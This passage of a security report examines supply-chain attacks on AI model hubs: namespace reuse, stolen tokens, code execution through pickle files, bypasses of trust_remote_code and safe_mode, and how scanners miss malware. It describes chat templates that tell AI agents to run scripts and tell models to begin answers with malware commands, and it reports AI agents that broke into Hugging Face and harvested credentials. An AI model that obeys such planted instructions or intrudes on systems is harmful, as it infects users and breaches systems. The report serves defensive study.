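An attacker can sometimes get a trusted name without stealing anything. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this model namespace reuse. When an owner deletes an account on Hugging Face, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then upload different files under the old models' names. Any program that still downloads a model by its old name will receive the attacker's version.

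If the owner simply deleted the account, requests for its models fail until the attacker recreates them, so somebody will probably investigate. The attack is more dangerous after a merger or a change of name. In Unit 42's example, a company called DentalAI moves its models to its buyer's account and then deletes its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so existing code keeps working and nobody updates it. If an attacker then registers DentalAI again and recreates the models, these take priority over the redirection, and users start receiving the fake models without any interruption.

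Unit 42 tested this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered Hugging Face models whose owners had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered an abandoned account name from each catalogue and used it to upload a model containing a reverse shell. When the services deployed these models, the researchers gained access to the environments that ran them. On Vertex AI they reached a container with limited access, while on Azure they gained the permissions of the machine serving the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register.

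These were demonstrations, and the researchers removed the malicious code afterwards. They show that an attacker can take over a trusted name with no more effort than registering an imitation of it. On npm, an attacker had to persuade the developer of event-stream to hand over the package, but this attack doesn't involve the original owner. It has fewer possible targets than typosquatting, because it only works when the owner has left and people still use the name.

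Google has scanned its catalogue daily for abandoned models since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks their deployment. This protects Vertex AI customers but not people who download directly from the hub. Unit 42 advises those users to pin a model to a specific version's identifier. The attacker's new repository won't contain that version, so a pinned request should fail instead of fetching the fake. Users can also keep their own copy of a model they have checked.

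### Stolen tokens and the hub itself

An attacker can publish under a trusted name more directly by stealing the owner's access token, a string of characters that lets a program act for the account. In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that the intruders had reached authentication secrets of this kind stored there, according to *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024).

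A larger intrusion followed in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes uploads. They then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew were affected and advised members to replace their own tokens. It found no evidence that the intruders had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, and it verified that its published software was clean.

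This was the closest the hub has come to the third regularity's worst case, because someone who could write to any repository would benefit from users' trust in every publisher. The company's finding of no evidence of changes does not prove that nothing changed, but it had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders to examine.

None of these incidents was a confirmed takeover of a major model publisher's account. The closest case is the attack on the image-recognition package ultralytics, but the attackers distributed that malware through PyPI, not a model hub. The third regularity is plausible for hubs, since well-known publishers have many users who load new files without reading them, but it is largely untested. Attackers may not have needed takeovers while imitation worked, or a takeover may have gone unnoticed.

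Two-factor login would only partly reduce this risk. It protects an account whose password has leaked, but someone with a stolen token can normally use it without logging in. GitHub has begun to withdraw npm tokens that bypass the second factor. A publisher on Hugging Face can limit the damage from a stolen token by giving each program its own token with only the permissions it needs. For example, a server that only loads models can use a read-only token.

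### Whether a worm could spread between models

None of the campaigns above spread by itself from one model to another. To spread this way, the npm worms needed three things that are scarcer on model hubs: code that ran without anyone's approval, credentials on the infected machine, and other people who would soon install whatever the worm published with those credentials.

Custom model code runs only if the user allows it, and a chat template in a restricted engine can't reach the operating system. Many machines that load models also don't need a publishing token, whereas many npm users also publish packages. Infecting a popular model would not infect the derivatives that others had already made from it.

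The size of model files would not necessarily stop a worm from spreading, because it could add a short Python file to an existing repository or change a line of its configuration without uploading gigabytes of weights. Users who had not pinned a version would receive the change the next time their software checked for new files.

The fake models that JFrog found in November already contained some parts of a self-spreading attack. According to ThreatRoundup, their code read the environment settings of the victim's machine, where tokens are often stored, and sent what it found to a repository on Hugging Face, using a publishing token that the attacker had built in. The code didn't use its victims' tokens or touch their models, so it could not spread, but it didn't need to if the aim was only to steal credentials from companies that serve models.

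People who fine-tune or convert models are the most likely to spread an attack. They load other people's files, hold tokens that can publish, and have users of their own. They also install packages, so a worm like ChainDrop could steal a hub token and spread to the hub. Attackers already use package registries and model hubs together. VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face* describes a package that fetched its malware from a public repository on the hub and saved stolen files in private datasets there.

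AI agents could provide the missing automation. Three of Düzgün's models already had templates containing instructions for agents to run a script. If such an agent also had permission to publish models, the script could insert the same template into them, and no user would have to turn on trust_remote_code. ThreatRoundup recommends that companies let their model servers download from Hugging Face but block them from writing to it. That would stop the spread even after a machine had loaded a malicious model, but it can't protect people who publish models, because they need write access.

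## How can opening a model run code, and do safe file formats stop it?

The second regularity from package registries is that attackers put their code in the earliest step that runs automatically, usually installation. Models have no installation step, so the nearest equivalent is loading, when a program reads a model's files into memory. If the pattern carries over to model hubs, malicious models should mostly attack during loading. The file format largely determines whether they can.

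### A pickle file is a list of instructions

In memory, a trained model is a collection of Python objects, including arrays of numbers, settings and the layers that use them. To share the model, its developer has to turn these objects into a file, a step called serialization. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle, and PyTorch, a popular library for building models, uses it.

A pickle file doesn't simply record what the objects contain. As Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) explain in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, it holds a sequence of instructions for rebuilding them. The program that reads the file carries out the instructions in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values from which it takes the newest first. In simplified form, these instructions rebuild a date:

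| Instruction | What the reading program does | What is on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Looks up Python's function for making dates | The function |
| Several instructions that add values | Adds the numbers 2026, 12 and 5 and groups them | The function and the three numbers |
| REDUCE | Calls the function with the three numbers | The date 5 December 2026 |
| STOP | Hands over the result and stops reading | Nothing |

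This design lets pickle rebuild almost any object, because the file can name whatever function makes it. But the reading program doesn't check that the function makes anything. If the file named Python's print function and supplied the word "hello", opening it would print "hello" on the screen. An attacker can instead name a function that runs commands on the computer. The program calls the function while it is still reading the file, so the commands run before the user can examine the model.

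Casey and colleagues tested how many real models an attacker could alter in this way. They took model files from 4,023 of the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024 and added a harmless instruction that wrote one word to a new text file. When they loaded the altered files, the instruction worked in 10,096 of 10,528 (96%). Most failures happened because the test machine lacked a library the model needed.

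Not all of these files ran the code automatically. About 1,900 were in ONNX, a format that describes a model as a graph of standard operations. The researchers put code in a description field of these files and then ran it themselves, so a real attacker would have to persuade the victim to run it. Among the pickle-based files alone, the success rate was 95%.

### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face created safetensors, first released in September 2022, to store weights without any instructions. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header, which is structured text that lists each array's name, number type, shape and byte range. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

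Suppose a model has two arrays. The first has two rows and three columns of 4-byte numbers, so it takes up 24 bytes, and the header lists its range as 0 to 24. The second has four 2-byte numbers and takes up bytes 24 to 32. If the header is H bytes long, the whole file must be exactly 8 + H + 32 bytes. Düzgün points out that the loader rejects a file that its listed arrays don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end.

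The format has no equivalent of pickle's REDUCE instruction, so an attacker can choose any numbers and labels but can't name a function for the loader to call. The loader could still have a bug, though it does much less than a program that reads pickle. It checks a short list and copies bytes into arrays.

The safetensors format is too simple to save a model's architecture or the state of an unfinished training run, both of which pickle can save. A program that loads a safetensors file therefore has to get the architecture from the loading library or, for newer designs, from custom model code that the user must trust.

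### The same idea on npm

In July 2026, npm took a similar approach to safetensors and began blocking dependencies' install scripts by default unless the developer approves them. The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) reports that GitHub described install scripts as the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem". The new default removes automatic execution and doesn't try to recognise bad code, so disguising code to fool a scanner doesn't help an attacker if the code never starts.

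GitHub had to block several ways for packages to run code. Some packages have no install script but contain a build file, and npm used to compile these automatically. Version 12 blocks this too, and it no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the developer allows it. GitHub explains that a dependency from Git could include a settings file that replaced the Git program itself, allowing code to run even if the developer had turned install scripts off.

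According to Stéphane Robert's blog, npm's default block applies only to dependencies' scripts, so a project's own scripts still run. pnpm, a rival installer for npm packages, stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025, eighteen months before npm did, according to the same blog.

The new npm default is more like trust_remote_code than safetensors. A developer can still approve an install script, which then runs with all its old powers, while a safetensors file contains no code to approve. Install scripts and custom model code are about equally rare, appearing in 2.2% of npm packages and 1.74% of Hugging Face repositories. Most users lose nothing by refusing to run them. But some of the exceptions are popular, including DeepSeek-R1, and a person who often has to approve code may stop reading it before approving it.

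### How many models use a safe format

In July 2024, pickle was still the most common format. Zhao and colleagues found that it accounted for just over 55% of the models they counted on Hugging Face, with 51.0% in PyTorch's pickle-based files and 4.1% in other kinds of pickle.

Casey and colleagues reported a similar figure from that March, with 59% of 22,834 model files in unsafe formats. But they counted ONNX and NumPy's array format as unsafe, while Zhao and colleagues rated both as safe. Pickle-based files alone were about 38% of the total. They were probably less common here because the sample contained only popular repositories, whose publishers may have changed formats sooner.

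Safetensors has since become the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face and other hubs, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), though the announcement doesn't give the percentage of models that use it. Hugging Face is also working with PyTorch's developers on using safetensors inside PyTorch. That could matter more than the hub's default, because many developers probably save models in their library's default format.

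However, a new default doesn't remove the old files. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7% of moves to safetensors came from Hugging Face's automated conversion tool. Of the repositories that used it, 98.7% kept their old PyTorch files beside the new ones. Counting repositories with a safetensors file therefore greatly overstates how many have stopped offering pickle. The safe copy doesn't protect a user whose program loads the old file.

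Converting a model to a safe format is also risky, because someone has to read the unsafe file to make the safe one. OSV's *CVE-2025-14926* (2025) describes a flaw in the transformers library's conversion code for a speech model called SEW. (CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities.) Converting a malicious copy of the model could run the attacker's code. People who convert models for others would be safer using an isolated machine that holds no publishing credentials.

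### Restricting what an unsafe file can do

Because so many pickle files are still in use, developers have also tried to make them safer to read. With its weights_only setting on, PyTorch still follows pickle's instructions, but it rebuilds only arrays and simple data types and blocks all other imports.

In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a specially made file run code even with weights_only turned on. It affected versions up to 2.5.1 and was fixed in 2.6. The setting still blocks ordinary malicious pickles, so it is much safer than unrestricted loading. But pickle files can contain instructions to call functions, so a mistake in the restrictions can let a file run malicious code.

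Keras, another library for building neural networks, has Lambda layers, which let a developer use any Python function as a step in a network. Saving the model also saved the function's compiled code, which could run when someone loaded the file. The 15 malicious models in Zhao and colleagues' study that were not pickle files all used Lambda layers. Keras later added a file format that describes the network in JSON, a common text format for data, and a setting called safe_mode that blocks code in Lambda layers by default.

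*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six ways around these protections, three in Keras and three in Skops, a similar format for the scikit-learn library. All six let a model run any code the attacker chose.

The first Keras flaw shows why using JSON wasn't enough. The file identified each layer by name, and Keras looked up that name in Python. Keras didn't check that the name belonged to a layer, so an attacker could name an ordinary system function instead. Version 3.9 limited the lookup to approved modules, mostly Keras's own, but the researchers then found a function inside those modules that turned safe_mode off.

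Their third method used Keras's older HDF5 format, for which the library silently ignored safe_mode. Google's security team first declined to treat this as a vulnerability and told the researchers that it no longer considered safe_mode a reliable security boundary. The Keras developers fixed the problem in version 3.11.3.

A text format is no safer than pickle if its loader calls functions named in the text. ONNX avoids most of this risk by limiting models to a fixed set of operations, and safetensors goes further by describing only arrays. These restrictions also make both formats less flexible.

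Names such as "safe_mode" also affect how safe people feel. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models. With safe_mode off, participants rated their comfort at 4.5 out of 10 on average, and 83% worried that the model could run arbitrary code. With it on, average comfort rose to 7.8 and 15% had that worry. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not apply more widely, but the change was large. The added comfort is not justified, because the setting does not make loading as safe as its name suggests.

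### Models that need their own Python code

A publisher with a new architecture may have no alternative to custom model code, however safely the weights are stored. Siddiq and colleagues measured how often this happens on five hubs. They counted repositories that carried a "custom code" tag or contained Python files with the names that loading libraries look for. They also checked what protection each hub had documented by October 2025:

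| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Main protection for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | Automated scans and prominent warnings |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | Community guidelines |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | A warning after download |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | A prompt before the code runs |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | Maintainers review contributions |

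The total is about 46,000 repositories. None of the five hubs fully isolates custom code from the rest of the user's machine.

The number of new Hugging Face repositories containing custom code rose from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link that peak to the release of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which prompted many people to publish modified versions. These publishers often copy an existing model's files, so unsafe code in those files could spread to the modified versions.

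Not every Python file in a repository runs when someone loads the model. The researchers traced the loading process and found that it could reach 67,009 of 128,487 files, or about half. Several automated tools found plenty of careless code in those files but no clear evidence of malware. On Hugging Face, about two thirds of the weaknesses classified by one tool, Semgrep, involved reading untrusted data unsafely, mainly with pickle. A repository can therefore store its weights in safetensors and still use pickle through its own Python code.

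Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 developer discussions of trust_remote_code and a similar setting on PyTorch Hub. Some developers thought the setting only let the library read a model's description. Others confused it with pinning a version. The two are separate protections, and someone who needs custom code should ideally use both. Pinning keeps the publisher from changing the code after the user has read it, but it doesn't make the original code safe.

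### When the setting fails

Users can refuse to run a publisher's code by leaving trust_remote_code off. In 2026, researchers described several flaws in Hugging Face's own libraries that could let that code run anyway.

The most serious flaw was in transformers, the main library for loading language models. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces it to a feature that downloads faster versions of some calculations, called kernels, from the hub. A field in a model's configuration file could name any repository as the source of a kernel. The library would then download and run Python code from that repository without warning the user or checking trust_remote_code.

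An attacker could exploit this even if the weights were in safetensors, because the configuration is a separate file. To a reviewer, the entry would look like a technical option for speeding up the model. The attack also required the user to have an optional package called kernels. According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions from 4.56.0, released in August 2025, until version 5.3.0 fixed it in March 2026. Spanish national cybersecurity institute INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists all versions before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. The narrower range is probably right, since Pluto Security found the flaw and identifies the version that introduced it.

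Pluto Security's count of about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions during those six months greatly overstates the exposure, because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security replies that the package is common on machines with graphics processors, which often hold valuable credentials. That may make each exposed machine a better target, but it doesn't increase the number of exposed machines.

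Its figures on updating are more worrying, since weekly downloads of fixed versions didn't overtake those of vulnerable ones until 32 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Digregorio and colleagues saw similar delays with Keras, where versions from 2023 still got more downloads than most newer ones. ChainDrop probably benefited from the same slow updating on npm.

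A second flaw in transformers let a model's publisher use the configuration file to override a user's refusal to run remote code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes the flaw in version 5.2.0, which occurred when the library loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. Even if the user had set trust_remote_code to false, the library read another value for that setting from the downloaded configuration file and used it when loading a component of the model.

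The diffusers library, which loads models that generate images, video and audio, had a related problem. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that the library checked for custom code at one stage and loaded it at another. Because the two stages used different rules, a Python file with a particular name passed the check and then ran.

They found a second way to exploit the gap. The library first downloaded the configuration and checked it, then downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request. A publisher who changed the repository between the two requests could add code after the check. The requests were only about 0.3 seconds apart, so an attacker couldn't reliably hit a chosen victim. But a publisher who repeatedly made and reversed the change in a popular model's repository would eventually catch some users. Requesting one fixed version prevents this attack, because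 both requests then receive files from the same version.

Another researcher reported three more variants, including some in which loading a model from the user's disk skipped the check. Diffusers 0.38.0, released around the end of April 2026, fixed all of these flaws by moving the check to the point where the library imports the code. This design is more robust because the library can no longer import code without checking it.

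Zaban and Shani also found a flaw in the transformers library that affected people who had agreed to run a model's code. The library could sometimes download a newer version of the code than the one present when loading began. It printed a warning but still ran the new code.

All these cases resemble the Git problem that GitHub fixed in npm. In each, a setting appeared to turn off code execution, but code could still run another way. Safetensors can't prevent this kind of failure, because the code comes from elsewhere in the repository or from another repository.

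### The Mir2k models

The two GGUF models from the Mir2k account, which Düzgün reported in November 2026, show that an attacker can use a model file to deliver malware without making the loader run any code.

A GGUF file begins with a header, followed by the model's settings, a list of its arrays, and the arrays themselves. The loader uses the list to find each array and ignores anything after the last one. The attacker added a Windows trojan at the end of the file, where it had no effect on the model's answers and the loader never ran it. A safetensors loader would have rejected a file with extra data at the end.

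At first, nothing in the model prompted users to run the hidden program. On 26 November, the attacker changed the chat template stored in both files, adding an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of commands for the user to run. If the user copied that line into a Windows command window, the commands extracted the trojan from the model file already on the disk and started it.

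This delay helped the attacker, because anyone who inspected the template when the models first appeared would have found no such instruction. However, people who had downloaded the files earlier had the trojan but not the new template, so they were unlikely to run the trojan by accident, though it remained on their disks.

The Mir2k models don't strictly contradict Zhao and colleagues' 2024 rating of GGUF as safe from code injection, because loading them didn't run the trojan. But most users care about more than whether loading a model runs code. They expect that using a model in a "safe" format won't infect their computer, and ordinary use of the Mir2k models led to a request to run malware.

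Switching to safetensors would have prevented only half of the attack, by keeping the trojan out of the weights file. Safetensors models also have chat templates, usually in a separate file, and an attacker could use one to direct users to download the trojan from a website instead. The templates in Düzgün's other three models already targeted AI agents in a similar way.

GGUF loaders could adopt the safetensors rule and reject files with unexplained bytes at the end. Until they do, users can rebuild a file so that it contains only the parts the loader needs. Düzgün published a tool, gguf-radar, that does this without changing the weights.

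### What a safe format guarantees

The 91 malicious models from 2022 to 2024 fit the second regularity well, because their code could run as soon as someone loaded them. But MalHug was designed to detect that kind of code, so it would have missed attacks that started after loading.

The attacks documented in 2026 mostly needed more help from the victim. The Qwen2 cryptocurrency miners and the fake models that JFrog found depended on trust_remote_code. The fake Privacy Filter asked users to run a script, and Mir2k's models asked them to copy a command. The registry research would predict this if safer defaults had closed the earliest point and attackers had moved to the next one. But the cases are few, and Hugging Face was also scanning pickle files during these years, so attackers may have avoided pickle because they expected scanners to catch it, rather than because users had stopped loading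 it.

Reading a safetensors file runs none of the publisher's instructions unless the loader has a bug. This protection doesn't cover the configuration, the chat template or the Python files in the same repository. A user can reduce the risks from those files by leaving trust_remote_code off, keeping the loading libraries up to date and pinning a version. Any of these protections can fail, so it also helps to limit what a successful attack can reach. In Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026), Jeremy Powell, security chief at the software company Sumo Logic, recommends controlling outgoing connections, separating networks and protecting credentials.

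The safetensors format also doesn't check whether the weights themselves are safe. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 experiment that hid malware by making tiny changes to a model's weights. An attacker could store such weights in a valid safetensors file. Unlike a behavioural backdoor, though, the malware would need another program to extract and run it.

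## How well do scanners find malicious packages and malicious models?

Safe file formats don't remove every way for a model to run code, so hubs, like registries, also scan uploads. The fourth regularity from package registries is that malicious packages are rare and attackers adapt to the scanners. If this holds for model hubs, their scanners will raise many false alarms for each malicious model they detect, and attackers will put their code in places the scanners don't cover.

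Researchers measure a scanner's accuracy by its recall, false-positive rate and precision. Suppose a registry receives 1,000 uploads, of which 10 are malicious, and a scanner flags 9 of those 10 along with 20 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of malicious uploads that it flags, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless uploads that it flags, is about 2%. But its precision, the share of flagged uploads that are malicious, is 9 out of 29, or about 31%. Precision falls as malware becomes rarer, even if the scanner doesn't change.

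### Eleven detectors on the same packages

Guo and colleagues ran 11 detectors of npm malware, some in several variants, on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless ones. The harmless ones came from npm's most downloaded packages, which tend to cause more false alarms than typical packages. The labels were also uncertain, since three experts reviewed 7,787 versions that earlier collections and security advisories had listed as malicious and rejected 1,367 of them.

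These six results show the range. The last column follows from the study's counts:

| Detector | How it decides | Recall | Precision | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj (static version) | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% | 86% |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Hand-written rules, some of which trace where data goes | 89.9% | 97.0% | 2.5% |
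| SAP_DT | A decision tree trained on 102 malicious samples | 65.6% | 99.9% | 0.07% |
| GENIE | Strict rules about data flowing to a server | 46.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | 98.2% | 0.7% |

The detectors differ so much because malicious and harmless packages call the same functions. For example, build tools and programs that give an attacker remote control both run system commands. Packj flags any package that uses one of 56 sensitive functions, so it flags nearly all the malware but also most of the harmless packages. One of GENIE's main rules flags a package only if it sends at least three kinds of information about the computer to the same server. Harmless packages seldom do this, but the rule misses malware that steals only one or two kinds.

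IntelGuard's recall was 49 percentage points higher than SocketAI's, although both used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI prompts the model for a judgement and then prompts it to challenge that judgement, which often makes it abandon a correct detection. IntelGuard first retrieves similar cases from a collection of more than 8,000 reports on known threats. Guo and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI from a published description, so the commercial service may do better.

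About 21% of the malicious versions contained no malicious JavaScript. Their entire attack was a command that npm ran from the package's settings file during installation. A detector that reads only program files can't find such an attack, and it would also miss a malicious entry in a model's configuration file.

Running several detectors helps only if they miss different attacks. When Guo and colleagues counted a package as flagged if either IntelGuard or another detector, MalPacDetector, flagged it, recall rose from 94% to 97% and precision fell by less than two points. Adding Packj to GuardDog in the same way produced 665 more correct detections and 6,015 more false alarms.

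### How detectors age

The detector SAP_DT caught 87% of the malware published in 2021 but only 39% of the malware from 2023. Malicious packages in the collection had become simpler, not better hidden. They averaged 6.8 sensitive function calls in 2023, compared with 12.5 in 2021, and the share using any evasion technique fell from 38% in the years up to 2020 to 22% in 2024–25. A short package that runs a single command looks much like an ordinary one to a detector that has learned to associate malware with scrambled text and many suspicious calls.

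*MALGUARD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline on PyPI. The researchers trained detectors on malware from 2021 and 2022 and tested them on later packages. The recall of XGBoost, a common method that combines many decision trees, fell from 80% on the older malware to 53% on malware from 2024. The recall of a detector built on a small language model fell from 91% to 71%.

IntelGuard stayed above 91% from 2021 onward in the npm comparison. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its use of known cases instead of learned surface features. Hindsight may partly explain the result, because IntelGuard dates from 2026 and its threat reports could describe some of the attacks in the test.

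### Trials on new PyPI uploads

Roughly half the packages in these laboratory tests were malicious, compared with almost none on a real registry. A trial on new uploads therefore gives a better idea of how a scanner would perform there.

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, tested an XGBoost detector on 91,949 PyPI releases from 37 days in spring 2025. They identified 216 of the releases as malicious, using two public malware databases and their own review of the alerts. The detector gives each release a score, and whoever runs it chooses the score at which it raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more malware and causes more false alarms:

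| False-positive rate allowed | Malicious releases caught (of 216) | False alarms | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |

At the 0.1% setting, the detector found a daily average of 2.48 malicious releases and raised 2.18 false alarms, but it missed 124 of the 216 malicious releases. To catch 90% of them, someone would have had to review about 250 alerts a day.

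GuardDog caught 90% of the malware in the npm comparison while flagging 2.5% of harmless packages. When Montaruli and colleagues allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless packages in a PyPI collection, it caught 6.6% of the malware. The two tests used different packages, but the contrast shows that recall means little without the false-positive rate.

Gao and colleagues tried their own detector, MalGuard, on 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. It flagged 144, of which reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. That is a precision of 78%, compared with 99.6% in the laboratory. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were demonstration packages uploaded as tests and six were pranks. The reviewers checked only the packages MalGuard flagged, so the trial doesn't show how much malware it missed.

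Both trials suggest that the malware on PyPI is not especially well hidden, though some attackers may be responding to scanners. In an earlier 80-day trial, Montaruli and colleagues found some form of obfuscation in 66 of 254 malicious packages. When they automatically disguised known malware, their original detector's recall fell from 95% to 24%. Training it on disguised examples raised recall on such packages to 87%. On real uploads, the same training raised the number of obfuscated packages it found only from 59 to 65, because few attackers used elaborate disguises.

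Of the 92 malicious releases that the detector caught in the spring 2025 trial, only 35 had the malicious code in the build script setup.py, where earlier studies of PyPI had found most of it. Montaruli and colleagues suggest that attackers are avoiding a file that many scanners watch. The figures may also reflect what the detector was good at finding, since they exclude any malware it missed.

### What reviewers can tolerate

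PyPI began a pilot scanning project in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false alarms. Vu and colleagues, cited by Montaruli and colleagues, interviewed PyPI's maintainers and found that they could spend about 20 minutes a week reviewing alerts, at roughly one minute each. A scanner can therefore raise only about 20 alerts a week if the maintainers are to review them all.

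Montaruli and colleagues argue that their detector meets this limit because its false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week to review. But a reviewer can't tell which alerts are false before looking at them. The detector raised 173 alerts in 37 days, or about 33 a week, and checking them all would take more than half an hour a week. PyPI has since gained a full-time safety engineer, so it can presumably review more alerts than it could at the time of the interviews. Review time is still limited, though, so a registry may prefer a scanner that misses half the malware to one that misses a tenth if the first raises fewer false alarms.

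A company has an easier task because it needs to check only the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues also ran their detector on 1,596 new releases of 584 packages that a large software company depended on. At the sensitive setting that had caught about 90% of the malware on PyPI, the detector raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, just over one a day. No attack hit those packages during the trial, so the trial couldn't measure recall. A company that uses a few dozen AI models could likewise accept a false-positive rate that would produce too many alarms for Hugging Face to handle.

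### npm begins to scan before publication

On 28 July 2026, npm announced that it would scan each new package before anyone could install it. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes the change but doubts that it will be enough, because GitHub's existing detection let hundreds of malicious packages a day stay published.

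The ChainDrop worm began to spread a week after the announcement, though it isn't clear how many releases npm was already scanning by then. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September someone published four packages containing a version of the Shai-Hulud worm within an hour, and all four passed the scan. The worm's file was identical to one that attackers had used in May, when they published 639 malicious versions of the @antv packages. Security companies had published the file's digital fingerprint months earlier, so even a simple check against a list of known malware would have caught it.

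Guo and colleagues believe that npm malware was mostly undisguised because no compulsory scan existed. If they are right, the new scan should lead attackers on npm to hide their code more often.

### What scanners on model hubs inspect

Hugging Face checks files in several ways. ClamAV, an antivirus program, compares files with signatures, which are patterns from known malware. A second scanner reads a pickle file without running it and lists the functions the file refers to. The hub also displays results from a scanner by the security company Protect AI. HiddenLayer notes that after the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face uploaded all the files from the repositories it studied to VirusTotal, which checks each file with many antivirus programs.

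Antivirus programs are good at recognising malware that somebody has already analysed. In the laboratory test by Gao and colleagues, VirusTotal flagged 81% of known malicious PyPI packages. It would probably miss new malware more often. None of these checks examines the behaviour trained into a model's weights, so a behavioural backdoor would pass them all.

A pickle file can call any Python function, so a pickle scanner has to distinguish dangerous functions from safe ones. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a scanner with a list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function not on the list. Using a list of permitted functions avoids this problem but flags many harmless models, because different AI libraries need different functions and keep adding new ones. The paper cites a tool called Pickleball, which builds a separate permitted list for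 each library and still has a false-positive rate of 20.2%.

Hugging Face uses both kinds of list. If a function is on neither, the hub displays its name and lets the user decide whether it is safe. Liu and colleagues expect users to stop reading these notices after seeing many that turn out to be harmless. Users who do read them may still miss a danger, because some functions can run commands but have names that don't suggest it.

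A single function, getattr, caused almost all the false leads that Zhao and colleagues found in pickle-based models. They counted 3,775 uses of it, and none was malicious. Hugging Face labelled getattr unsafe because it can look up other functions by name, including dangerous ones, but programmers use it constantly for ordinary purposes. The other flagged functions they counted in pickle files had only 78 uses in total. That is close to the 76 malicious pickle models they eventually confirmed, although the two figures don't match exactly because one counts uses and the other counts models. Still, a scanner that ignored getattr would give attackers an easy way to avoid detection.

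MalHug, the paper's own detector, avoids most of this noise by examining what the code does with the functions. The other five scanners in the comparison check only which libraries and functions appear in a file. Three of them read only pickle files, and none inspects the Python scripts that load datasets.

### What the scanners have missed

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained reverse shells but that the hub's scanner had not flagged. The company named the technique nullifAI. In both models, the pickle data was broken shortly after the malicious code. Picklescan, the scanner that Hugging Face used, checked whether a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it reported an error for a damaged file without flagging the malicious code. Python executes pickle instructions one at a time, so the malicious code would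 run before Python reached the damage.

The attacker had also compressed the models in a format that PyTorch's normal loading function can't open, so ReversingLabs thinks the models were probably a test of the method and not a serious attempt to infect people. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed its scanner to handle damaged files.

Liu and colleagues searched for such gaps systematically and tested four scanners: the open-source programs Picklescan and ModelScan, and the two online services on Hugging Face. They first looked at how AI libraries pack pickle data inside archives and compressed files, identified 22 arrangements that a library would load, and placed an obvious malicious instruction in each. Protect AI's service did best, but it handled only three of the 22, and not all of those completely. The other 19 got past every scanner. The scanners missed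 the instructions because they didn't open the files correctly.

The researchers then looked for Python functions that an attacker could misuse but a list might omit. They found 133 in Python's standard library and three widely used packages, and put each in a plain pickle file that all four scanners could read. Protect AI's service missed 89% of them, and the other three scanners missed nearly all.

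These percentages don't estimate how much real malware the scanners miss, because Liu and colleagues searched for weaknesses, whereas many attackers use the best-known functions. Protect AI has since updated its service in response to some of the findings, so the rates describe the scanners as they were in 2025. The study still shows that an attacker willing to do some research could get past any of the four scanners, and that a list of forbidden functions will always be incomplete.

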